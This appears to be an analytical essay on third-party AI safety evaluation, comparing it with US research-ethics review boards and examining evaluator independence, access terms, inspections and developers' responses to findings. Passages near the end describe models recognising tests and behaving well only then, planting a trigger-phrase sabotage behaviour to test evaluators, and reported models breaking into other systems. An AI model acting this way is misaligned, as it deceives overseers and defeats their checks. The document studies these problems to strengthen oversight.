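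How much duplicate review is avoided depends on how many sites choose to accept another board's decision. Take a trial at 20 hospitals, where the lead hospital's board reviews the protocol first. If ten of the other 19 accept its decision, ten boards review the trial, compared with 20 if none accept and one if all do. The lead researcher then has to manage both shared and separate reviews, which could take more coordination than either alone.

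Letting institutions choose whether to use a central board also does little to persuade reluctant ones. Flynn and colleagues found that people at hospitals without experience of outside boards trusted them less, and that accreditation wasn't enough to reassure them. They needed to work with one, but most had little reason to try. Flynn and colleagues therefore wanted government funders to require a central board in some research networks, as a neurology network called NeuroNEXT already did, so that hospitals would gain experience before any general mandate. This would also have produced better evidence, because under a voluntary system most of the evidence comes from institutions that already like the idea of single review.

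### Sharing one AI evaluation among several users

The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is one model that several organisations want checked, such as five hospitals that plan to use it or regulators in five countries. One evaluator could test whether the model can help someone make a pathogen and share the findings, because the answer doesn't depend on which regulator is asking. Local evaluators would still need to check whether the model gives safe medical advice in a particular language or works with a hospital's own records.

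Suppose n organisations need the same core review, which takes c person-months, and each also needs a local check. If sharing the core review adds k person-months of coordination for each organisation, then

work saved = (n − 1) × c − n × k

The organisations need local checks either way, so these don't affect the saving. With five organisations and a core review of six person-months, sharing saves 19 person-months if coordination takes one person-month per organisation, but only four if it takes four. If it takes five, sharing creates more work than it saves. Two organisations benefit only if coordination takes less than three person-months each. The formula holds only if nobody repeats the core review. If each organisation repeats it, as some American hospitals did, sharing saves nothing and adds the coordination work.

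Because an evaluator's findings are usually confidential at first, the developer would have to agree in advance who can see the full report and who gets only a summary. A standard agreement like SMART IRB could settle most of these terms once, leaving only a few to agree for each review, such as which model version it covers and who pays. StrokeNet's experience suggests keeping an up-to-date contact at every organisation and setting a real deadline for renewals.

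Set-up time is a bigger problem for AI than for medical research. A trial can run for years, so waiting 42 weeks for the first approval may still be worthwhile if later sites need only four. A frontier model may have a successor in that time, so an agreement to share evaluations should cover a developer's future models as well as its current one. StrokeNet similarly had sites sign up to the whole network rather than to each trial.

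Concentrating reviews may also lose knowledge of how a particular company works. METR thought the flaw its employee found in Anthropic's monitoring would have been very hard to spot without such knowledge. An evaluator that sent every developer the same questionnaire would probably have learned only that Anthropic monitored its agents. Local-context forms have the same weakness, because a board can ask only about differences it has thought of. A shared evaluation team could reduce the problem by including someone who has worked with the developer's systems and asking the developer's engineers open questions as well as standard ones.

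Organisations that rely on a shared evaluation would also keep some duties. A hospital that connects an evaluated model to its patient records creates a system the evaluator never saw. Its managers could easily mistake the evaluation for clearance of the whole system, much as some researchers mistook a completed local form for permission to begin. The agreement should list what the evaluator didn't test and name who must test it before anyone uses the system on patients.

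## Choosing and paying evaluators without losing independence

When many organisations rely on one review, it matters a great deal who picks the reviewer and who pays. The United States has decades of experience with this in research ethics, because sponsors of drug trials have moved much of their review work from university boards to independent IRBs. An independent IRB doesn't belong to any institution that conducts or sponsors research, and is usually a company paid by the study's sponsor.

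### How independent boards came to review so much drug research

Independent IRBs made up only about 2% of the active boards registered in April 2021, but GAO found that they reviewed 48% of certain drug research that year, up from 25% in 2012. University boards reviewed 42%. FDA officials said the pandemic had stopped a lot of research at universities and hospitals, which may have raised the independent boards' share in 2020 and 2021. The pandemic probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because their share had been growing since 2012.

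Companies were paying for more trials and wanted quick reviews. Federal agencies also made independent boards easier to use. In 1981 the FDA began to require review of drug studies run from doctors' private offices, which had no board of their own. Later, the health department clarified that a hospital would not be liable for an outside board's violations. The single-IRB rules then favoured boards with experience of multi-site trials.

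As independent boards became profitable, private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, began merging the boards. WCG formed in 2012 from two boards, Western and Copernicus, and has since bought four more. Advarra formed in 2017 from Chesapeake and Schulman, which had already bought six others between them, and later bought three more. By 2021, WCG and Advarra reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards. Independent boards reviewed 48% of all drug research, so the two companies reviewed about 44% of the total.

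### Whether sponsors can buy a lenient review

Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that review boards owned by private equity might put profit or speed ahead of participants' safety. Three thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a protocol, and to approve it quickly, to please a client. A sponsor that dislikes one board's decisions can send its next trial to another board.

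Sponsors could get lenient reviews this way even if every board were honest. Suppose a protocol has a serious flaw, and each board has a 70% chance of noticing it and refusing approval. If the boards judge independently and the sponsor can keep trying until one approves, then

chance of approval = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

where n is the number of boards it can try. The chance is 30% with one board, 66% with three and 83% with five. Mergers reduce n, which helps. But two large companies competing for the same sponsors may each be more afraid of losing one. A rule that sponsors must tell each board about earlier refusals would help regardless of how many boards there were.

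Independent boards defend their speed by saying they have more resources. Four of them told GAO that a first review took about a week, compared with three to eight weeks at three boards based in institutions. Experts said independent boards often meet at least weekly, pay their members and have enough staff, while university boards depend on volunteers with other jobs. AAHRPP, the accreditation body, has accredited both WCG and Advarra. Two boards without private equity backing also said that private-equity-backed boards had paid for training across the industry, and this praise is more convincing because it comes from outside those companies.

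The boards also try to separate review from sales. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample kept people from the business side off the review board. Some barred members from owning shares in the company, or stopped investors from seeing which protocols the board was reviewing. Federal rules don't require any of these measures. Some experts told GAO there was no evidence that recommended practices such as these led to more ethical decisions or better protection.

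University boards have conflicts too, because they review research that earns their institutions money. GAO cites a 2015 survey in which 25% of academic board members with conflicts of interest had voted on a protocol despite the conflict, and 20% did not always disclose it.

We can't tell whether independent boards are more lenient than institutional ones, because nobody has compared the two on the same protocols in large numbers. The best-known evidence against independent boards is a 2009 GAO undercover test, in which one of three approved a fictitious device. In the later sample, two of the six independent boards routinely visited research sites, compared with four of the five institutional boards, but a board inside a hospital can visit that hospital much more easily. Fast approval could reflect either good staffing or careless reading.

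### Who chooses and can dismiss AI evaluators

AI developers have more control over their reviewers than drug sponsors do. Both can choose who reviews them, but a sponsor must have a review board, while most AI developers can go without an evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual audit, but the developer still hires the auditor.

OpenAI picked the four organisations in its November pilots. According to Transluce, OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because these people will see valuable secrets. But a company could use the same power to keep out a critic, so evaluators should publish how many people the developer rejected and on which of the three grounds.

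Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI can still influence Transluce through future access. Developers rarely need to dismiss an evaluator because they can choose not to invite it back. If the first report is embarrassing, OpenAI could lose interest in the fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

### What evaluators asked for and what they got

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, set out its minimum conditions in September, two months before the pilots began. The table compares these conditions with terms that Transluce and Apollo Research accepted.

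| Subject | Forum's minimum conditions | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests (Transluce) |
| Employees | Candid one-to-one conversations | Evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who are not on an approved list (Apollo Research) |
| Redaction | Time-limited, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information" (Transluce) |
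| Board of directors | Prompt, unfiltered contact | Evaluators can take concerns directly to a board committee, which also gets the full report (Transluce) |

The redaction terms differ more than they seem to. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI could ask to remove most of the evidence from a report without breaking the agreement. Transluce also can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though such models were a large part of the case for embedding evaluators. The board committee will see those results, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on them.

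Apollo Research has some protection against abuse of these powers. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's summary of the terms, which says OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how redactions affected its conclusions. This is useful, but readers still can't judge the missing evidence for themselves.

Under a different rule, Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation". Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also weakens the evidence that is hardest to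 get from documents.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw in a monitoring system, because publishing it immediately could help attackers, or a model, exploit it. It makes much less sense for a finding that a model is more dangerous than the company had said, because there may be nothing to fix and the public may need to know quickly. One option would be to allow a delay only for findings that somebody could exploit.

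Charnock and colleagues recommend terms close to the forum's. They want developers to grant any extra access an evaluator requests or give a specific reason for refusing. They also want serious unresolved concerns to go to the board and, if other mechanisms fail, to a government body. Going to the government would matter most when the board itself is the problem, but the government body would need the power and staff to act.

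### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees point out what evaluators have missed. An evaluator who can speak only to approved people about approved subjects is less likely to find a problem the company doesn't already know about.

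OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools. The lack of standards is a reasonable explanation for starting small, but a weaker one for the limits on interviews, because the forum had already published what it considered the minimum.

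Apollo has since criticised the pilot too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". If the scope stays that narrow, Apollo may be unable to answer its original questions about internal use. Before the pilot, Apollo Research had warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

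Apollo's public complaint is mildly encouraging about its independence. An evaluator that cared only about its next invitation would probably have kept quiet.

### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

The forum published its main standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. It consists of minimum operating conditions and a checklist. METR used it for its four-company report, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so it will be reporting against rules it helped create. Professions often begin by writing their own rules, but someone else should eventually check them.

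The most detailed criticism comes from *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). AEF-1 includes a question about whether any staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. This wording leaves out people who have just quit, finished a consulting contract or received a job offer. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

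Bak-Coleman gives several examples that show the checklist is too narrow. A member of the METR team that produced its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Another person left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the four-company report, which covered OpenAI. A co-author of Transluce's mental health evaluation of GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own report for the job talks, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. The examples don't show that any of these people changed a finding.

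Ownership by competitors is another gap. AEF-1 rules out financial control by the developer under review, but Bak-Coleman argues that it doesn't expressly rule out control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four evaluators. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator with one developer as a shareholder and that developer's rival as a possible buyer could have reasons to judge the rival too harshly or too kindly, and a reader couldn't easily tell which.

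Bak-Coleman also criticises the standard for its treatment of family and friends, for ignoring the incentive to protect future access, and for letting an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The first and last problems would be fairly easy to fix by adding questions to the form. The incentive to protect future access is much harder to address that way, because it affects every evaluator that hopes to be invited again. Removing it would take a law or contract that guarantees access regardless of what the evaluator's last report said.

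### METR's personal ties to developers

The dispute became personal after the Hugging Face investigation. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Critics also pointed to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money and people into AI safety. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies.

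METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to judging frontier models.

METR's reply about timing answers the charge that a board member's wife investigated his company well, because he wasn't on the board yet. It would be more complete if METR also said when the couple first knew he might join the board. It also doesn't settle what should happen now, since METR is still working at OpenAI. The obvious solution is to keep the investigator out of METR's reviews of OpenAI. METR has about 35 staff, so this would disrupt its work very little unless she has skills that nobody else there has.

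The charge about effective altruism is harder to assess. A shared worry about catastrophic risk might make evaluators too alarmed, whereas people usually fear that a reviewer close to a company will be too lenient. But evaluators with similar backgrounds may also overlook the same things. The forum wants evaluators at the same company to be free to publish their disagreements, which would help if they don't all recruit from the same circle.

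### Four ways to pay

**Fees from developers** are the simplest way to increase supply, because the money grows with the number of models. Ethics boards expanded this way. The forum accepts fees that don't depend on the findings, but even a fixed fee can influence an evaluator that wants the next contract. If four developers each provide a quarter of its income, one critical report could cost it that quarter. A developer that changes evaluators soon after an unfavourable report is a warning sign. Consistently favourable reports from an evaluator with one big customer would also be suspicious, although the customer may be careful. The forum also rules out other significant business with the developer, so a planner should ask any large consultancy what else it sells to the company it evaluates.

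**Philanthropy** removes that pressure and has recently paid for fast growth at METR. But donors can lose interest, and the ICML study found that evaluators' funding sources were concentrated. Donors may also own shares in AI companies, which can matter even if they never interfere, because an evaluator can guess what would annoy them. A planner should worry if an evaluator won't publish its list of large donors, or if it stops examining a company soon after a donor invests there. Multi-year grants help, as does a reserve large enough for the evaluator to survive losing its biggest donor. If an evaluator has an annual budget of $10 million and one donor gives $6 million of it, a $6 million reserve would give it a year to find a replacement.

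**Government money** could pay for reviews that no developer wants and no donor finds interesting, and it could come with legal power to demand access. Evaluation capacity would depend on whether legislators renewed the budget and whether a public body could pay enough to attract staff, when METR offers some of its staff more than $500,000. Evaluators would face political pressure instead of commercial pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. It would be a clear sign of trouble if officials delayed or withheld reports that embarrassed a favoured company, or if a director were removed just after a critical finding.

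**A levy with assigned evaluators** makes developers pay for evaluation without letting them choose the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from the industry, accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers could no longer try one auditor after another, so a flawed case in the earlier example would have a 30% chance of approval however many auditors existed. Auditors could also criticise a developer without risking their next job, as long as the clearinghouse assigned work based on quality.

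Developers could afford the levy. In the earlier example of 15 standing teams, each of the five developers would pay $5.4 million a year, or about $10.8 million if the teams were paid at METR's rates. A stable income would let new auditors hire staff before they had customers, which could increase the supply of auditors more than any other method.

But the proposal makes the fee opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad result could stay out. The clearinghouse would also be subject to government oversight, so it would still face the political pressure that the federation worries about. And a neutral official might assign an auditor who doesn't know the developer's systems, which would make reviews slower and possibly worse. If developers could veto assignments, it would be important to track the share they rejected, because if they rejected half, they would in effect be choosing their auditors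 again.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The risk is greatest when passing a review gives the developer something valuable, such as proof of compliance or protection in court, because the developer then has a strong reason to want a pass. An evaluator that only publishes findings can offer the developer less. A planner could use developer fees for routine testing and keep philanthropic or levy money for reviews that decide whether a company may go ahead.

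### What strict conflict rules would cost

Strict rules reduce the number of people who can do the work. Suppose 40 of 100 qualified evaluators have worked or consulted for a frontier developer in the past four years, split evenly among five companies. The effect depends heavily on how the rule is written:

| Rule | Evaluators available for each developer | Reviews possible a year |
|---|---|---|
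| Disclose all ties | 100 | 30 |
| No reviews of a recent employer | 92 | 30 |
| No reviews of a recent employer or its competitors | 60 | 18 |

As assumed earlier, reviews take up 60% of staff time and each requires 24 person-months. The second rule doesn't reduce total review capacity if staff can be reassigned, because the eight people who can't review one company can review the other four. Extending the rule to competitors would greatly reduce capacity, because all five companies compete and the 40 people could then review none of them.

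The strictest rule would affect specialist reviews first. If 10 of the 100 evaluators can assess biological risks and half of those 10 have recent ties, the rule would cut full biological reviews from three a year to one or two.

PNAS's four-year period would also be hard on this field. ChatGPT had just come out four years ago, so for many people the period would cover all their experience with models like today's. A one-year ban on reviewing a former employer, with disclosure for the other three years, would keep most evaluators eligible and cover the time when friendships and unsold shares are most likely to matter. Shares are easier to deal with than experience because an evaluator can sell them.

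According to Bak-Coleman, the main American heart associations have a less drastic rule for competitors. A guideline panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product can discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former employee of a competing AI company run tests and explain how such systems work, while people without ties write the conclusions. This works best in larger teams, because one or two people can't separate the two jobs.

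The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have. Europe's Code of Practice has an exemption for developers that find no qualified evaluator. If the definition of independence were so strict that hardly anyone met it, more developers could use the exemption, and some models would get no outside review.

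## Checking whether reviews are any good

Even a completely independent evaluator can miss a dangerous flaw, and the figures that review offices usually collect rarely show when this happens. Nine of the 11 organisations running IRBs that GAO looked at measured their own performance, but mostly by the number of reviews, turnaround time, customer satisfaction and compliance with regulations.

Suppose one board reviews 100 protocols, ten of them seriously flawed, and catches nine of the ten. A second board reviews 200 protocols, 20 of them seriously flawed, and catches eight. The second board has completed twice as many reviews but let 12 flawed studies through, while the first let through one. If the second board is also faster, it will look better on most of the figures that boards collect.

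According to the University of Pennsylvania's description of AEREO, a research consortium, researchers have studied the costs of ethics review in detail but have done little work on its benefits. One reason is that when a board prevents a harm, there is usually no record of it.

### Few inspections, mostly of paperwork

Two federal agencies inspect American ethics review boards. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) covers research that the health department conducts or supports, and the FDA covers trials of the products it regulates. There were about 2,300 boards when GAO reported in 2023. OHRP aimed to do three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would need about 410 years to visit each of the 1,641 organisations it oversaw. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021.

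OHRP inspects boards more thoroughly than the FDA does. It sends eight to ten people, who examine 30 to 50 studies and watch one or two board meetings. The FDA sends one or more inspectors, who look at no more than three protocols. Over those 12 years, 52% of OHRP's routine inspections found that a board had broken the rules, while 4% of the FDA's inspections found problems serious enough for regulatory action. The FDA's figure leaves out lesser problems, and the two agencies mostly visited different kinds of institution, so only part of the gap comes from OHRP's more thorough inspections.

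Neither agency had measured whether the boards protect participants. The FDA's most common serious findings were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. The advisory committee SACHRP (2023) acknowledged that inspectors tend to check what is easy to count, such as whether enough members attended, and seldom challenge a board's weighing of risks and benefits. A board that made bad decisions could therefore pass an inspection if its records were in order. Inspections do sometimes go further, and OHRP has found boards that approved studies without enough information about the risks to participants.

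Even the choice of boards to inspect relied partly on bad data. Both agencies consider how many protocols a board reviews, but one organisation had reported the combined total for its eight boards as each board's own figure. OHRP did not check these numbers.

### What has changed since 2023

The FDA has made some progress. In 2024 it found that independent boards, which review about half of the clinical research it regulates, made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. Inspecting every board every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as the agency was doing. The FDA decided to inspect independent boards at least every five years and to set no timetable for the rest. This is a sensible use of a small inspection staff, since a flaw in a busy board's procedures affects far more studies.

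OHRP has shrunk since GAO reported, when it had about 21 staff, three or four of them in the division that checks compliance. By spring 2025 it had about ten, compared with about 40 at full strength, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. *Rising Above Fear, Rutgers HRPP Trainer Rallies for OHRP* (Defino, 2025) reports that the cuts included the office's director, who had been in the job for six months. In June 2026, 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Vigils Newsletter 6/21/26* (2026) still described OHRP as having lost its key leaders and more than half its employees. Public Citizen and 27 UNIHTED both oppose the cuts, but the health department itself told GAO in December 2025 that staff reductions were slowing OHRP's work.

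Even before the cuts, one difficult case could take up most of the OHRP compliance staff's time. An investigation of the New York State Psychiatric Institute, which began after a participant's suicide in 2021, probably took 60–70% of the compliance division's time, a former head of the division said in a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

There is still no official measure of effectiveness. GAO had asked the agencies to convene experts to look for one and adopt it if appropriate. The agencies held the meetings, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although the health department had adopted no new approach. SACHRP, a committee that had advised on the question, had worked since 2003. The government cancelled its March 2025 meeting and then disbanded it, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes.

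### Giving several reviewers the same case

If boards apply the same rules to the same protocol, large differences between their decisions suggest that some of them are making mistakes. McWilliams and colleagues (2003) compared how 31 American boards reviewed the same genetic study of cystic fibrosis. The boards rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. Some gave it expedited review, but most gave it full-board review.

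In England, the Health Research Authority runs exercises in which several committees review the same application and staff compare the minutes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises. They identified the concerns committees raised most often and calculated what share of each committee's points these made up. The average share was roughly a quarter in one exercise and a third in the other. This measure penalises thorough committees, because a committee that finds a problem nobody else noticed gets a lower score.

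SACHRP also points out that boards can disagree without any of them being wrong. The ethical principles behind the rules sometimes conflict, and one board may care more about participants' freedom to accept a risk while another cares more about protecting them from it. Comparing boards' reasons is therefore more useful than comparing their verdicts. If five boards notice that a consent form omits a known side effect and a sixth doesn't, the sixth has probably made a mistake. But if all six notice it and still disagree about whether the trial is worth the risk, more training won't help much.

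AI evaluators rarely assess the same case in a way that lets anyone compare their results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 101,955 public results on AI models from 30 organisations. Of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. For the 180 combinations with results from both a developer and an outsider, the developers gave none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders gave about 17% of them. If two such results differ, it is therefore hard to tell whether one evaluator made a mistake or the two ran different tests.

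In an exercise for AI evaluators, each would get the same saved copy of a model, the same access and the same number of days, and would submit a report before seeing the others'. The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests something similar for a single test. The auditor would run the model with the company's own tools and with a standard set-up, then publish both scores to show how much of a score comes from the tools.

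The comparison should separate differences in evidence from differences in judgment. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of about 24 depending on how it counted cheating, so two evaluators with identical test results could publish very different numbers. Giving every evaluator the same transcripts and documents would isolate disagreements in judgment, and would cost much less than having each one repeat the tests. Three full reviews of one model, at six person-months each, would cost $450,000 at the rate assumed earlier.

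Raw agreement can also look better than it is. Suppose two evaluators each clear 90% of models. Even if they decided at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two evaluators agree on 85% of models, κ is only (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17, because they agree mostly by both clearing nearly every model. A high κ would be more reassuring, but evaluators with the same training and tools may also agree because they overlook the same things.

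### Planting a bad case

A planted case has a known answer, so it can catch a mistake that every reviewer makes. In GAO's 2009 undercover test, one of three independent IRBs approved a study of a fictitious medical device. The board later agreed to take on no new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new participants in ongoing ones, and it eventually closed.

GAO also registered a fictitious IRB with OHRP, which accepted it. Officials said that registration was never meant to check quality and that they lacked the staff to verify applications. OHRP has since added a warning to its website that registration doesn't mean a board is competent.

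One approval out of three proves that a board could fail badly, but three boards are too few to estimate reliably how often boards do. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 1% to 91%. GAO also tested only independent boards, so we can't tell whether university boards would have done better. According to GAO's 2023 report, experts had proposed methods for judging boards, including mock protocols, but nobody had widely studied or used them.

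Planted cases could test an AI evaluator in several ways. Someone could train a copy of a model to sabotage code whenever a certain phrase appears, and see whether the evaluator finds the behaviour. A much cheaper test would be to hide an error in a risk report, like the missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". To test an embedded team, a developer could leave a gap in a test system's monitoring and time how long the team takes to notice.

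A useful test needs many cases. If an evaluator catches all of n planted flaws, its true miss rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. That is 63% after three flaws, 14% after 20 and about 5% after 60. Sixty full reviews of fake models would be absurdly expensive, but an evaluator could read 60 doctored transcripts in a few days. Success with transcripts would then say little about its skill at designing tests or interviewing engineers.

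The developer under review shouldn't choose the flaws, because it would benefit from an evaluator that passes easy tests and misses hard ones. A government body or another evaluator could choose them instead. The flaws also have to look real. A board that suspects GAO is behind an odd protocol will read it more carefully than usual, so its result will be a poor measure of its ordinary work.

### Following up what happened later

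Reviews are supposed to prevent harm, but GAO found no validated measure of how well IRBs do this. A participant's safety also depends on the researcher, the sponsor and the hospital, so the board's contribution is hard to isolate. Boards are allowed to approve risky studies, so a death in a trial doesn't prove that the board made a mistake. SACHRP thought measuring how much harm boards prevent would take a randomised trial or something similar.

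The SUPPORT trial shows how hard outcomes can be to interpret. From 2004 to 2009, 22 American hospitals assigned premature infants to higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within the accepted guidelines. The lower level reduced an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of the infants who received it died. Paediatricians changed their guidelines as a result. OHRP later faulted the lead hospital's board for approving consent forms that did not describe all the foreseeable risks, including death. Counting deaths would not have revealed that failure, because the forms would have been just as deficient if every infant had lived.

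Federal officials considered a central database of adverse events, partly to compare boards, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the data would be valid. Comparing boards this way is also difficult because a board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews surveys, regardless of how well either does its job.

Outcomes for AI models have similar problems. A model may cause no harm because the evaluator was right, because the company's safeguards worked, or because nobody has yet tried to misuse it. Outsiders may also not hear about failures. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organisations' systems. Holz then pointed out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified this.

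Predictions are easier to score than harm. An evaluator could state the probability that an outside team will demonstrate a particular dangerous ability within six months. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such predictions, with lower scores being better. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If one of ten such events happens, an evaluator that gave each a 10% chance scores 0.09, and one that always said 50% scores 0.25.

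Checking predictions against later events works better for a model's abilities than for accidents, because a good warning about an accident may prevent it and make the prediction look wrong. METR's next company-wide exercise could test its May 2026 warning about more robust rogue deployments, although a numerical prediction would be easier to score.

### What companies did about evaluators' findings

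Correct findings protect nobody if developers ignore them. The most complete evidence on whether developers act on findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

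Most of these didn't call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

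| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant findings with such a response | 25 of 179 | 14% |
| Significant findings without one | 154 of 179 | 86% |
| Adverse findings taken up in policy | 40 of 211 | 19% |

Only one of the 40 policy cases involved binding action.

A company may have responded to a finding even if no response is documented. It could fix a problem within a day and tell only the evaluator. It might keep quiet about a new safeguard because describing it would help attackers, or credit its own staff because they had already found the same flaw. It might retrain its next model on examples of the failure and mention only that the new model is safer. All of these cases would count among the 154. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from mid-2026.

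The true response rate depends on how often companies acted without saying so. If they did this for a share q of the 154 findings, then

response rate = (25 + 154q) / 179

The response rate is 14% if companies acted on none of the undocumented findings and 57% if they quietly acted on half of them. For companies to have responded to half of all findings, they must have quietly acted on about 42% of the undocumented ones. That is possible, but there is no public evidence for it, and a company that wants credit for its safety work has good reason to publicise its fixes.

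The study could also make evaluation look less effective than it is because it starts from published reports. If an evaluator privately warned a developer and the developer fixed the model before release, there may be no published finding to count. But a documented response isn't necessarily a good one. A new safeguard may fail, and unless somebody tests it again, the public has only the company's word that it works. The Belfer Center rightly concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently in ways outsiders can trace and verify.

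*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay that draws on work at the campaign group ControlAI, goes much further. It argues that the plan for making AI safer through evaluations is broken, and that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. The Belfer figures give some support to the first claim. Whether the second is true depends on how people use the results. A weak evaluation helps developers if they may release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, but not if they must first show that a model is safe, because it leaves them without the evidence they need.

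The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, based on oversight in fields such as drugs, transport and finance. A simple version would give the developer 90 days to reply to each serious finding with a fix, a reason for rejecting the finding or a date for a decision. The evaluator would then retest any fixes. Charnock and colleagues point out that detailed public reports help readers judge whether a company's proposed action is adequate, but take more work and can expose weaknesses in the company's systems.

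### Models that recognise tests

A dangerous model can also pass a well-designed test by recognising that it is being tested. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that it could undermine their evidence.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of real situations of a certain kind, recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Then

misbehaviour seen in tests = b × (1 − r)

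If b is 2% and r is 90%, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of tests. Over 500 tests, the evaluator will see one case on average instead of ten, with a 37% chance of seeing none. If the model recognises every test, running more tests won't help.

Evaluators can search a model's reasoning for statements that it suspects it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down. They can also make the tests more realistic and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Apollo argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access, which covers a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Records of the model's real work inside the company would also help because they show how it behaves outside tests, though it might still behave differently if it believes somebody reads them.

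A model that can recognise tests can therefore make all the other checks look more reliable than they are. Three evaluators who test the same model may agree that it is safe because it recognised all their tests and behaved well during them. A model with a planted flaw may also be easier to catch than one that learned on its own to hide its behaviour.

### Why access alone isn't evidence

Outside evaluators need better access, but access doesn't guarantee a useful evaluation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous. After developers promised to let evaluators in, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. An evaluator could spend four months in a developer's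 office, read thousands of documents and still be unable to say how likely the model is to sabotage its successor.

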